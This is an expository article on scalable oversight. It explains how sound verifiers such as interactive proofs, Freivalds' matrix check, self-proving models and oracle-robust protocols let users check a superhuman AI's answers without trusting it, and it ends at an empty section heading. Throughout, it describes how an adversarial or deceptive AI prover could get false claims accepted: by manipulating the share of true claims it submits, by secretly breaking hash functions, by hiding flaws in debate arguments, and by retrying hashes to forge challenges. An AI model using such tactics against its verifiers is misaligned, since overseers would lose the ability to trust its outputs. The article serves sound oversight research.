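# Relying on a sound verifier instead of trusting a superhuman AI model

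## Moving trust from the model to the verifier

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work their supervisors cannot do themselves or cannot afford to check in full. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and outputs one bit for each law, indicating whether the company violated it. A human expert could read the same pages and check every bit, but few would pay for that to get a single training example.

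One way to deal with this is to study the model until someone is willing to vouch for it. The alternative is to accept an answer only after a weaker party, whom the user trusts, has checked it. This leaves open whether the model itself is trustworthy. Computer scientists call the capable, untrusted party the prover and the weaker, trusted party the verifier. The prover, here usually an AI model, supplies an answer with some support for it. The verifier, which can be a program, a small model or a person, accepts or rejects the answer.

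Suppose a prover claims that 1,022,117 is not a prime number. Someone checking this by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on would try 168 primes before reaching 1,009, the first that divides it evenly. But if the prover sends the factors 1,009 and 1,013, the verifier can multiply them and confirm the claim in a minute. The product is the same whether the factors came from a mathematician or from a machine built to deceive. If the prover instead claims that 1,000,003 is composite, when it is actually prime, it can't send factors that pass the check, because no two whole numbers above 1 multiply to a prime.

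### Soundness and completeness

The factor check never accepts a false claim and always accepts a true one that comes with its factors. Harder problems rarely allow both, so the theory names and quantifies each property separately.

- **Soundness:** for every prover in a stated class, whatever its strategy, and for every false claim, the verifier accepts with probability at most s. The number s is the soundness error.
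- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover such that, for every true claim, the verifier accepts with probability at least c.

Soundness must hold for every prover strategy, including those nobody has thought of yet, so a single trick that works breaks it. Completeness requires only that there is an honest strategy that convinces the verifier, and other honest provers may fail. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) writes the two conditions with these quantifiers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) adds that the two error rates must sum to less than 1, which means the verifier must be more likely to accept an honest proof than the best lie (c > s). Without that condition, a verifier that ignored the prover and flipped a coin would qualify.

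### Where the idea comes from

Both conditions go back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted a definition that covered both classical proofs, which can be written down in a book, and proofs a lecturer explains in class, where listeners can interrupt. Their prover has unlimited computing power, while their verifier has to work quickly but may ask questions and flip coins.

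A toy version of their first example shows how that can catch a lying prover. A number is a square modulo 7 if it is the remainder when some square number is divided by 7. Apart from 0, the squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, so 3, 5 and 6 are not squares. Suppose the prover claims, truthfully, that 3 is not a square. The verifier picks a random number from 1 to 6, squares it modulo 7, and flips a coin out of the prover's sight. If the coin lands heads, the verifier sends the result unchanged. If it lands tails, the verifier first multiplies the result by 3, again modulo 7. The prover must then say how the coin landed, which is easy because heads always gives 1, 2 or 4 and tails always gives 3, 5 or 6.

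Now let the prover claim, falsely, that 2 is not a square. On tails the verifier multiplies 1, 2 or 4 by 2, and the outcome is again 1, 2 or 4, each equally likely. The message carries no trace of the coin, so the cleverest prover imaginable can only guess. After twenty rounds a liar survives with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. (At this size anyone can list the squares. The method becomes useful with a huge modulus whose factors the verifier does not know, where nobody has a fast way to tell squares from non-squares.)

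László Babai independently devised a similar system, a game between King Arthur and the magician Merlin in which Merlin sees the king's coin tosses. Arthur's position is much like that of someone using a superhuman model, since he recognises Merlin's "supernatural intellectual abilities" but does not trust him (Babai and Moran, 1988). In December 1989, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan circulated a protocol for checking the permanent, a function of a matrix that resembles the determinant but is infeasible to compute even at modest sizes. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* recounts how this overturned the early view that interactive proofs were only a slight extension of ordinary ones. Adi Shamir then proved that interactive proofs can verify the answer to every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes.

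Researchers later applied this idea to AI. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weak judge. Anil and colleagues trained neural networks to play prover and verifier against each other in "prover-verifier games". In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) returned to a single prover, an AI model, with a human as the verifier. They object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. Guan and colleagues raise the same objection and point out that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model deserves trust.

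### The argument for trusting the verifier instead

Put as an argument, the proposal has four premises.

1. The verifier runs as specified.
2. Its soundness error is small against every prover the model could be.
3. Honest answers pass.
4. The statement that the verifier checks covers what the user relies on.

If all four hold, the user can act on an accepted answer without any belief about the model's motives.

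Premises 1 and 2 limit how often a false statement gets through. Premise 4 connects the statements to the user's decision by requiring that the checked statements include everything the decision depends on. The extent to which they do is called coverage. Suppose the model in the opening example reports on forty laws and gets all forty bits right, but the company has broken a forty-first. The verifier has made no mistake, but a director would be seriously wrong to conclude from the result that the company has broken no laws.

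Premise 3 is needed for usefulness, not soundness. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person questioning a language model, and its proofs keep the two properties separate. The completeness theorem assumes that the model answers adequately, but the soundness theorem does not.

Mathematicians have long worked this way without formalising it. Babai and Moran write that when a rumour spreads that a student has settled whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem in computing, people ask "Has Karp seen the proof?", meaning the complexity theorist Richard Karp, and hardly ever ask for the student's name. They suggest that the verifier may matter more than the prover.

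Relying on a sound verifier requires little knowledge of the model. In the original definition, the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover (here, the model) or know what it is, as long as the verifier can trust that its own coin flips are random. The user also doesn't need to understand how the model reached its answer. A model's explanation of its reasoning may have little to do with the process that produced the answer, which is a problem for a user who wants to understand the model but not for one who only checks whether the supporting argument is sound. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency".

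Trusting the verifier still requires some beliefs about what the model can do, which are implicit in the phrase "every prover the model could be" in premise 2. Some of the protocols that Chen and colleagues construct have statistical soundness, which holds against provers with unlimited computing power. Others have computational soundness, which holds only against provers that cannot solve certain hard problems, such as breaking a cryptographic hash function. Guan and colleagues avoid cryptography by rewinding the model to a saved state between questions, so that it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. Their guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier does not rewind.

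The reason for avoiding cryptography is that a user who relies on computational soundness has to believe that the model cannot break the cryptography, and that belief gets harder to defend as models get better at mathematics. Recent AI-discovered results, still under review, would if correct refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. A further result, which assumes they are correct, gives a faster attack on the discrete logarithm problem that underlies elliptic-curve cryptography. The concern remains even if none of these results survives review.

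### How likely an accepted answer is to be true

Soundness and completeness say how the verifier behaves once the truth of the claim is fixed. The user faces the reverse problem: the verifier has accepted something, and is it true? That depends on a further quantity, p, the share of true claims among those submitted. If true claims pass with probability c and false ones with probability s, Bayes' rule gives

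Pr(true | accepted) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)s).

If c = 0.9, s = 0.01 and half of 10,000 submitted claims are true, the verifier accepts 4,500 true claims and 50 false ones, so an accepted claim is true with probability 0.989. If only one in a hundred is true, the verifier accepts 90 true claims and 99 false ones, and the probability drops to 0.476. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, and the probability drops because a much smaller share of the submitted claims is true.

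For an ordinary tool with a track record, a user can estimate p and use the formula. An adversarial prover, one that chooses its claims and messages to get false claims accepted or to mislead, controls p. It can submit true claims for a year and then a false one when it matters, or it can submit only false claims, in which case every accepted claim is false however small s is. The user therefore cannot rely on the 0.989 figure against an adversary. The bound s still holds, so each false claim is accepted with probability at most s, whatever else the prover submits. Zhang and colleagues' verifier accepts a claim once a running evidence total passes a threshold, and they similarly warn that this total is not the probability that the claim is true. When s = 0, as with the factors, every accepted claim is true regardless of p. Anil and colleagues' ideal is a verifier with perfect precision, meaning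 that every claim it accepts is true, whatever the prover does.

The soundness error s must be smaller when a false acceptance would do more harm or the prover gets more attempts. If a false acceptance costs $10 million, s = 0.01 allows an expected loss of up to $100,000 for each false claim submitted. A prover that reaches this bound on each of a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one false claim accepted. Guan and colleagues ran their protocol at a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, roughly one in a trillion. At that level, even a million attempts have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false acceptance. The user can also cap the number of attempts, which helps most when s is not tiny.

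A benchmark's average error rate is not a safe estimate of s, because s depends on the worst case. Suppose a small model, used as a verifier, wrongly accepts 1% of the wrong answers in a test set. It might accept each wrong answer 1% of the time, or it might accept 1% of wrong answers every time. In the second case, a prover that finds those answers always succeeds, so s = 1. Babai's version of the definition only requires a true claim to win at least two thirds of the time and a false one at most a third, because playing the game many times and taking the majority result makes the error as small as anyone likes. This works when the errors come from fresh coin tosses, but not when the verifier accepts the same wrong answers every time. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore distinguish a verifier's expected loss, which machine learning mostly optimises, from its worst-case loss, which must be kept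 low in safety-critical uses.

### Which premise each objection attacks

One objection to Premise 1 is that checkers make mistakes. Babai and Moran thought undetected hardware failure highly unlikely, software error quite possible, and an oversight somewhere in a long proof very likely. They also insisted that the verifier toss the coins, because a prover that could predict the results would win the squares game every time.

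Human verifiers will make mistakes, so the theory has to account for them. Suppose a check, done properly, catches a false claim half the time, and the reviewer does it properly 90% of the time. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, a false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. To keep the probability of accepting a false claim below 1%, a claim must be required to pass eight checks, compared with seven if the reviewer were flawless. But repeated checks can also reject true claims. Even if the model answers every question adequately, the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes all eight checks is only 0.9⁸, or 43%.

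The hardest theoretical objections are to premise 2. Many tasks depend on an oracle, a source of answers, such as human judgment or a database, whose inner workings the protocol cannot inspect. Chen and colleagues report a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient verifier can handle all such tasks. If the result depends on every one of a great many oracle answers, the verifier has to check them all. Debate is also vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case with a flaw that is very hard to find.

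When the verifier is a language model, there is usually no proof of soundness. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which has one language model question another, makes no formal claim and measures whether accepted answers are more accurate than rejected ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, that difference in accuracy mostly disappeared, and the verdicts were close to chance. This test is also easier to pass than soundness, because it only requires accepted answers to be more accurate on average.

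Babai's fable about Merlin illustrates the case against premise 3. Arthur orders Merlin to pair 150 knights with 150 ladies for marriage so that each couple is fond of each other. Merlin sees that this is impossible. As proof, he presents a diagram of every possible pairing, with the flaw marked in each. There are 150! pairings (a number with 263 digits), and Arthur throws him out, suspecting that Merlin has missed one. Merlin then finds a set of 79 knights who between them care for only 78 ladies. Arthur checks this quickly and gives up the plan. Merlin was right both times, but Arthur could check only the second proof. The worry about superhuman models is that many of their correct answers will be like Merlin's first, with no quickly checkable proof to be found.

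The objection to premise 4 is that the verifier may check the wrong thing, or too little. In the running example of Zhang and colleagues, a conference organiser reviews a schedule proposed by a language model. The organiser lists the requirements before the dialogue begins so that the model's answers cannot change what is checked, but may still forget a requirement. A prover can also choose which true statements to offer. This is part of what AI safety researchers call informed oversight, the problem of getting an overseer to know what the model knows about its own output. The classical definitions do not help here. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff note in the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989) that the prover has to convince the verifier only when the claim is true, and does not have to prove the contrary when it is false. The verifier therefore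 can conclude nothing from the model's failure to mention the forty-first law.

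## How a weak verifier can limit what any prover gets accepted

Premise 2 requires a limit on what every possible prover can get accepted. Such a limit can be proved without studying provers. One example is a check for matrix products that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. The proof that the check works concerns only the verifier's arithmetic and coin flips, so it holds for any prover, whatever its nature or goals.

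### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The full product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover instead sends a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), where the last entry is one too large.

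The verifier could redo the multiplication, but for large matrices that is exactly the work it wanted to avoid. Instead it flips a coin for each column, which gives a random vector r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C really is the product, the two sides agree for every r. With the false C, the four possible vectors give:

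| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, so one round catches it with probability 1/2. If each round uses a new random vector, the false product passes 20 rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

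The same bound holds for matrices of any size and for any false product. Let D = C − AB be the matrix of errors. The check passes only if Dr is zero in every position. If C is false, D has a nonzero entry d somewhere, say in row i and column j. With every other coin flip fixed, changing the coin for column j from 0 to 1 changes position i of Dr by exactly d, so at most one of the two outcomes can make it zero. At least half of all vectors therefore expose the error. This holds for every nonzero D, so a cleverer prover cannot get around the bound by choosing a different one.

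The verifier can also use larger numbers instead of more rounds. If it draws each entry of r from the whole numbers 0 to 999,999, at most one of the million possible values for the last entry hides the error, so a single round is enough.

Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes a trillion multiplications by the textbook method. One round of Freivalds' check, using a random vector of zeros and ones, takes 100 million, because multiplying by 0 or 1 only means choosing which numbers to add. Twenty rounds take 2 billion, a five-hundredth of the textbook method. If one of the product's 100 million entries is wrong, a spot check that recomputes one random entry finds it with probability one in 100 million, while one round of Freivalds' check finds it half the time. The random vector mixes all the entries of a row together, so an error anywhere in the row is likely to show. Protocols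 for longer computations, such as the sum-check protocol, rely on a similar effect.

How much computation the check saves depends on how fast anyone can multiply matrices, but the soundness bound does not. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for matrices of side n, and the check takes about n². OpenAI claimed in November 2026 that no exact algorithm can get the exponent below 2.25, as Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. If that is right, checking large enough products will always take fewer steps than computing them. But the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the best exponent is 2, in which case the saving could be very small.

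### The prover must commit before it sees the challenge

The proof assumes that the prover settles on C before it learns r, the verifier's challenge. Suppose the prover knows in advance that r will be (1, 0). Multiplying by that vector returns only the first column, so the false product with 51 in its corner always passes, as would one with any other numbers in its second column. The soundness error of the round rises from 1/2 to 1, although the verifier does the same arithmetic.

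Repetition doesn't fix this. If the prover knows all 20 vectors and the matrices have more than 20 columns, it can always find a false product that passes every round. Each row of errors has to satisfy only 20 equations in more than 20 unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists.

Reusing a secret vector r is nearly as bad. The prover can submit a product with a single wrong entry in the first column. The verifier rejects it exactly when the first entry of r is 1, so the verdict reveals that entry. Repeating this for each column reveals the whole vector. Fresh coin flips for every claim prevent this, provided the prover cannot predict them or read them from the verifier's machine.

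The claim must also stay fixed. Suppose the verifier, to save effort, asks the prover for the value of Cr instead of reading C. The prover can compute A(Br) and send that, so the two sides match and the verifier learns nothing about C.

This last problem is serious in practice because many protocols involve a proof too long for the verifier to read in full. The verifier checks a few random positions instead, and the prover must not be able to make up their contents after learning which ones were chosen. Deployed systems usually prevent this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The prover first sends a fingerprint of the whole proof, then reveals the requested positions along with data showing that they match the fingerprint. A prover that can find two different proofs with the same fingerprint can wait to see the requested positions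 before choosing which proof to reveal them from.

Rewinding, the method of Guan and colleagues, gets the same effect without a hash function. Before each question, the verifier restores the model to its state just after it computed the long proof, so its answer can't depend on earlier questions, as if suspects were being questioned in separate rooms. Any proof system with several provers who cannot communicate can be turned into a rewinding one with the same soundness error.

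Guan and colleagues measured what this saves by replacing fingerprints with rewinding in Flock, a state-of-the-art proof system for checking large batches of hash computations. Their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's. However, the comparison assumes that saving and restoring the prover's state takes no time. With a real model, each restore copies the model's state, and the protocol restores it before every question, so some of the speedup would disappear.

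### Rounding errors and human errors

Freivalds' proof also assumes that the verifier computes exactly. Neural networks and most scientific software use rounded decimals, so an honest prover's answer will be slightly off and the verifier has to tolerate small differences. If it tolerates a difference of 0.01, a claim of 50.01 instead of 50 passes with every vector, so running more rounds doesn't help.

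One error of that size may not matter, but long computations have many steps. If the verifier accepts a result up to 1% too large at each of a hundred steps, a prover that uses the full allowance every time ends up with about 2.7 times the correct value. Honest rounding errors would partly cancel. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) construct a protocol that limits such errors for computations built from layers of additions and multiplications. They work backwards from the input and set the tolerance at each layer so that a large error in the output must cause a detectable error further down.

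The guarantee uses two distances from the exact result. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose answer is within the smaller distance, and with high probability it rejects any prover whose answer is beyond the larger one. The guarantee doesn't cover answers in between. Earlier systems for this kind of data avoid this gap by exactly verifying a rounded version of the computation. Their guarantee applies only to the rounded version, so someone still has to show that its output is close to the exact result.

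People make cruder mistakes than rounding errors, but the randomised check can help with those too. Zhang and colleagues compare a person who multiplies two matrices directly with one who spends the same total effort on five randomised checks. In their example, the five checks meet the targets for both false acceptances and false rejections, but the direct multiplication does not. They assumed how much mental effort each task takes instead of measuring it, so the example shows that the advantage is possible, not how large it is for real reviewers.

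### Guarantees that depend on what the prover cannot compute

Freivalds' check has statistical soundness because even a prover with unlimited computing power still faces the same coin flips. Hash fingerprints give only computational soundness. Some long proofs must share a fingerprint, since there are far more possible proofs than fingerprints, so the guarantee depends on nobody being able to find two that do.

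This distinction matters little in practice for ordinary software. Cryptographers have attacked the standard hash functions for years, so a company checking a contractor's computation can reasonably assume that the contractor has not secretly found an attack they missed. A user cannot safely assume the same of a superhuman model. Testing cannot rule out such an attack, because a deceptive model that had found one would have no reason to reveal it.

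A proof only has to withstand attack until the verifier accepts it, so an attack discovered next year does not make this year's accepted claims false. Encryption has to hold for longer, because someone who records encrypted messages today can read them whenever it fails, even decades later. But this difference in timing does not protect against an attack that the model can already carry out and nobody else knows about.

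The AI-discovered results that Guan and colleagues cite as a reason to avoid such assumptions were still unconfirmed in early December 2026:

- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** OpenAI published its refutation on 26 October. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified a slightly weaker result that would still refute the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports their warning that nobody should take their involvement as certification. Anthropic has announced a refutation of its own, and in December Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described both as claims.
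- **Elliptic curves.** Researchers in Bochum posted the attack as a preprint in late October. It describes how the running time grows as keys get longer, and nobody has publicly recovered a key with it, according to kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*.

In the first week of December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA separately warned that American AI companies had reported discoveries that weaken encryption now in use. The agencies named neither the companies nor the method and saw no immediate widespread threat, as Berliner Zeitung's *Bitcoin stürzt unter 45.000 Dollar* reports. Specialists inferred from the accompanying technical advice that elliptic curves were affected. On 5 December, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) still described the possible attacks as rumours.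 Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA had known of the weakness for a decade. That is speculation, but users of computational soundness have to worry about secret weaknesses of this kind, because the protocol would look the same from outside whether or not the prover knew of one.

This shows that AI models now produce serious candidates for attacks on assumptions that experts had considered safe. It is not evidence that hash functions are failing, and a proof system that needs only a hash function is safer than one that also needs elliptic curves. When a statistically sound protocol is practical to run, it is the better choice for a prover whose abilities nobody can measure.

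### Challenges that the prover computes itself

Blockchains and similar systems need proofs that anyone can check later without talking to the prover. The standard solution is the Fiat–Shamir transform, in which the prover hashes its claim and messages and uses the output in place of the verifier's random challenges. Any change to the claim changes the challenge unpredictably, so the prover can't easily fit a false claim to a challenge it already knows.

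The prover can keep trying, however. In the example above, a false product with the wrong number in its corner passes all 20 rounds only if every vector ends in 0. If a hash of the product determines the vectors, the prover can try 51 in the corner, then 52, then 53, until the hash gives 20 vectors that all end in 0. That takes about a million attempts on average, which a computer can do quickly, and the verifier receives only the attempt that succeeded.

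When a prover can retry unobserved, designers compensate by making each cheating attempt much less likely to succeed. Guan and colleagues note that Flock's default setting aims for 128 bits of security, so a cheating prover would need around 2¹²⁸ attempts, whereas 40 bits are enough when the prover gets a single attempt that the verifier observes. At a billion attempts per second, a prover would get through 2⁴⁰ attempts in about 18 minutes and 2¹²⁸ in about 10²² years.

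The second weakness is that the usual security proof treats the hash function as a random table of outputs, while a real hash function is a short, public program. More security bits do not remove this weakness. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed how to exploit it in a proof system of a kind used in practice. For any particular hash function, an attacker can design a computation around it and then produce an accepted proof that the computation had an output it did not have. The attack requires the prover to have a say in which program the proof is about, as an AI model would if it both wrote the code and proved what the code outputs.

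Someone overseeing a model usually doesn't need this technique, because they are present to flip coins after the model has committed and to count its attempts. Das and colleagues show how to reduce the exchange to one message each way without deriving challenges from a hash, though this relies on a different cryptographic assumption.

### Models trained to prove their answers

So far, the honest prover has been a program that someone wrote to follow the protocol, but a language model has to learn to follow it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model self-proving if it gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand and prove it sound before training starts.

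Their test problem was the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 1,071 and 462 it is 21. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, learns to output the divisor together with two further numbers, here −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both inputs and that

−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides 1,071 × (−3) + 462 × 7, which equals 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. Suppose the model claims that the greatest common divisor is 7, which also divides both inputs. It would need integers x and y such that 1,071x + 462y = 7. But 1,071x + 462y is always a multiple of 21, so no such integers exist, and the soundness error is zero.

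Completeness, unlike soundness, depends on how well the model has learned. If the model finds the right divisor but gets one of the two extra numbers wrong, the verifier rejects a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that soundness here has to hold against every prover, while the model's success at convincing the verifier is an average over a distribution of inputs. A model that succeeds on 95% of inputs might still fail on every pair of large numbers, which may be the ones the user needs. But the user would see a rejection each time it failed.

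Amit and colleagues train their models to imitate accepted proofs and also reward them whenever the verifier accepts. Rewarding a model for convincing someone is normally risky, because the model may learn to mislead. If the verifier's soundness error is zero, however, the model cannot earn the reward with a wrong answer, no matter how long it trains. If the error is small but not zero, the soundness bound limits how often a wrong answer can earn the reward.

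The drawback is that somebody has to devise a proof system for each kind of problem. Hammond and Adam-Day call such systems hand-crafted and expect the approach to scale better if the verifier can learn the protocol too. For example, they consider a model that writes code to a specification based partly on ordinary language and partly on background knowledge, and they assume that formalizing this specification is impractical.

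Freivalds' check tests whether one matrix is the product of two others, and the divisor check tests whether one number divides another. Both claims have exact mathematical definitions. Claims in mathematics and much of computing can be defined this way, though often only after considerable work. But no one has a mathematical definition of breaking a particular law, so a verifier for the claim that a company broke it has to consult a person at some point. The proofs above do not guarantee that the person answers correctly.

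## Checking answers that depend on human judgment

Theorists model the person the verifier must consult as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings the protocol cannot inspect. A computation can query the oracle, for example on whether a lawyer would approve a given clause, and get the answer in a single step.

Chen and colleagues use the example of training a language model to write legal contracts. Whether a contract is correct depends on human judgment of every passage. A useful protocol would let the verifier check a claim about the whole contract after asking a lawyer only a few questions.

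### Why the classical proofs do not carry over

The interactive proofs behind Shamir's theorem need a formula for the computation they verify. They turn the formula's logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "x and y" becomes x × y and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The arithmetic agrees with the logic on zeros and ones, but the verifier can also evaluate it at other numbers, such as x = 17, to catch false claims. A false claim leads to a different polynomial from the true one, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so they usually differ at a random number.

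A lawyer can judge how sound a contract is, but we have no formula for her judgment. We therefore can't evaluate it when the variable for whether a word is present is set to 17 instead of 0 or 1.

A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for every possible oracle. The classical proof systems do not relativize. Guan and colleagues cite researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) who hold that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This requirement is reasonable for contracts and court cases, but it is too strict for tasks with exact mathematical definitions, such as multiplying matrices.

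No protocol can fix this for every task. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this limit for the random oracle model (ROM), in which an oracle answers each new query with an independent random value. In this model, no proof system can cover all computations that query the oracle and still make checking a proof take much less work than running the computation. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover, and even if soundness is only required against provers with limited computing power.

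Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and counts as sound only if a lawyer would approve every one. Suppose also that some protocol always lets an honest prover convince the verifier that a sound contract is sound, and that the verifier asks the lawyer about 100 clauses. Then, for a sound contract, some clause, say clause 412, comes up in at most a tenth of the runs. Now replace the lawyer with one who would reject clause 412 but agrees with her on everything else. The contract is no longer sound, but a dishonest prover can send the same messages that the honest prover would have sent with the first lawyer. The verifier's run changes only if it asks about clause 412, so it accepts the false claim at least 90% of the time. To get the soundness error (the chance of accepting a false claim) below 5%, it would have to ask about more than 950 clauses.

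The opposite claim, that the contract is flawed, is easy to check because the prover can name clause 412 and the lawyer can read it. This is why debate works with any oracle, as long as the second model points out the flaw that the first one hides.

### How many spot-checks are enough

Suppose the prover gives a verdict on each of 100 clauses, and exactly one verdict is wrong. The verifier picks clauses at random, with repeats allowed, and asks the lawyer about each. A single check misses the wrong verdict with probability 0.99, so k checks all miss it with probability 0.99ᵏ. This first drops below 5% at k = 299, when the lawyer has done about three times the work of reading the contract once. If the verifier avoids repeats, it needs 96 checks, only four fewer than checking every clause.

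Far fewer checks are needed if a false conclusion requires at least 5% of the verdicts to be wrong. Each check then has at most a 95% chance of missing the wrong verdicts, so 59 checks bring the chance of missing all of them below 5%. Since only the share of wrong verdicts matters, 59 checks are also enough for a million clauses. With only 100 clauses, 45 checks are enough if none are repeated. Reducing the soundness error to 2⁻⁴⁰ takes 541 checks.

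As in Freivalds' check, the prover has to commit to its verdicts before the verifier reveals which ones it will check. The verifier also has to confirm that the conclusion follows from the verdicts, ideally without reading a million of them.

### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues construct protocols that meet both requirements. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the question is whether a company handled most of 1,000 complaints fairly, and the oracle is an expert who would say that 600 were handled fairly. If 99 of those answers change, 501 still count as fairly handled, so the output is the same. A prover that claims the opposite therefore has to misreport at least 100 answers.

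When all the questions are known in advance, as they are here, the protocol has four steps.

1. The prover puts every question to the oracle and records each question with its answer.
2. The prover and the verifier run an interactive proof that the record leads to the claimed output. The verifier needs to read only a few entries of the record. In return, the proof is only guaranteed to reject a record if more than a fraction ε of its entries would have to change before it supported the claim.
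3. The prover sends the entries that the verifier wants to read. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle itself and compares the answers.
4. The prover shows, with a classical interactive proof, that it recorded the right questions. This stops it from swapping a difficult complaint for an easy one. No human judgment is involved in this step, so the classical methods work.

To see why this is sound, suppose the claimed output is false. The true record then leads to a different output, and because the computation is robust, so does every record that differs from it in at most a fraction ε of the entries. Any record that supports the claim must therefore differ from the true record in more than a fraction ε of the entries, so a verifier checking the proof in step 2 rejects the claim with high probability. Steps 3 and 4 ensure that the entries the verifier reads are the ones in the true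 record.

In many tasks, later questions depend on earlier answers. A reviewer might ask whether a clause is ambiguous and, only if it is, whether the ambiguity could hurt the client. The prover can cheat by misreporting a few early answers to change which later questions belong in the record. It can do this in many ways, so it can wait to see which entries the verifier will check and then choose the version of the record that best helps it pass.

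Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send checksums at the start. A checksum is a short summary of the record, designed so that no two records close to the true one share a summary. For a list of yes-or-no answers, a simple checksum is the number of yeses and the sum of their positions. A list with yeses at positions 2, 5 and 9 has the checksum (3, 16). Moving a yes from position 5 to position 6 gives (3, 17), and no other list that differs in only one or two places has the checksum (3, 16). A list with yeses at 1, 6 and 9 has the same checksum, but it differs in four places. If the other checks already limit the prover to lists within one change of the true list, any two of those lists differ in at most two places, so only one of them can match the checksum.

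Unlike a hash fingerprint, this works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Once the record is fixed, the verifier works backwards from the last round of questions to the first, using one proof for each round.

The table shows how much the protocols require of the verifier, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The full computation involves ℓ questions, asked in d successive rounds, and has depth D, the length of its longest chain of steps. The input has length n, and the statistically sound protocols have soundness error 2^−σ.

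| Setting | Soundness | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions known in advance | statistical | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, later questions depend on earlier answers | statistical | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, with hash fingerprints | computational | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | computational | 1 | n |

With statistical soundness, the verifier can trade questions for computing time. With a million questions known in advance, a depth of 100 and ε = 5%, the verifier asks on the order of 20 questions and does around 5 million steps of computing for each unit of σ. A computation that is 5%-robust is also 0.01%-robust, so the verifier could instead run the protocol with ε = 0.01%, which takes about 10,000 questions and 20,000 steps per unit of σ. Both step counts exclude the time to read the input. When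 a lawyer has to answer the questions, asking 20 is clearly better, even with the extra computing.

Hash fingerprints remove most of the computing. The prover fingerprints its record and proves that it knows a record that has this fingerprint and leads to the claimed output. It then reveals 2/ε random entries, or 40 if ε = 5%, for the verifier to check with the oracle. A single run guarantees only that the soundness error is at most 1/2, so the verifier has to repeat it or check more entries.

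The polynomial protocol needs no robustness and only one question, because a false record disagrees with the truth at almost every point. Human judgment cannot be extended to such a polynomial. Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be, but the value at a random new point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts has to compute it.

### Restoring the model to a saved state

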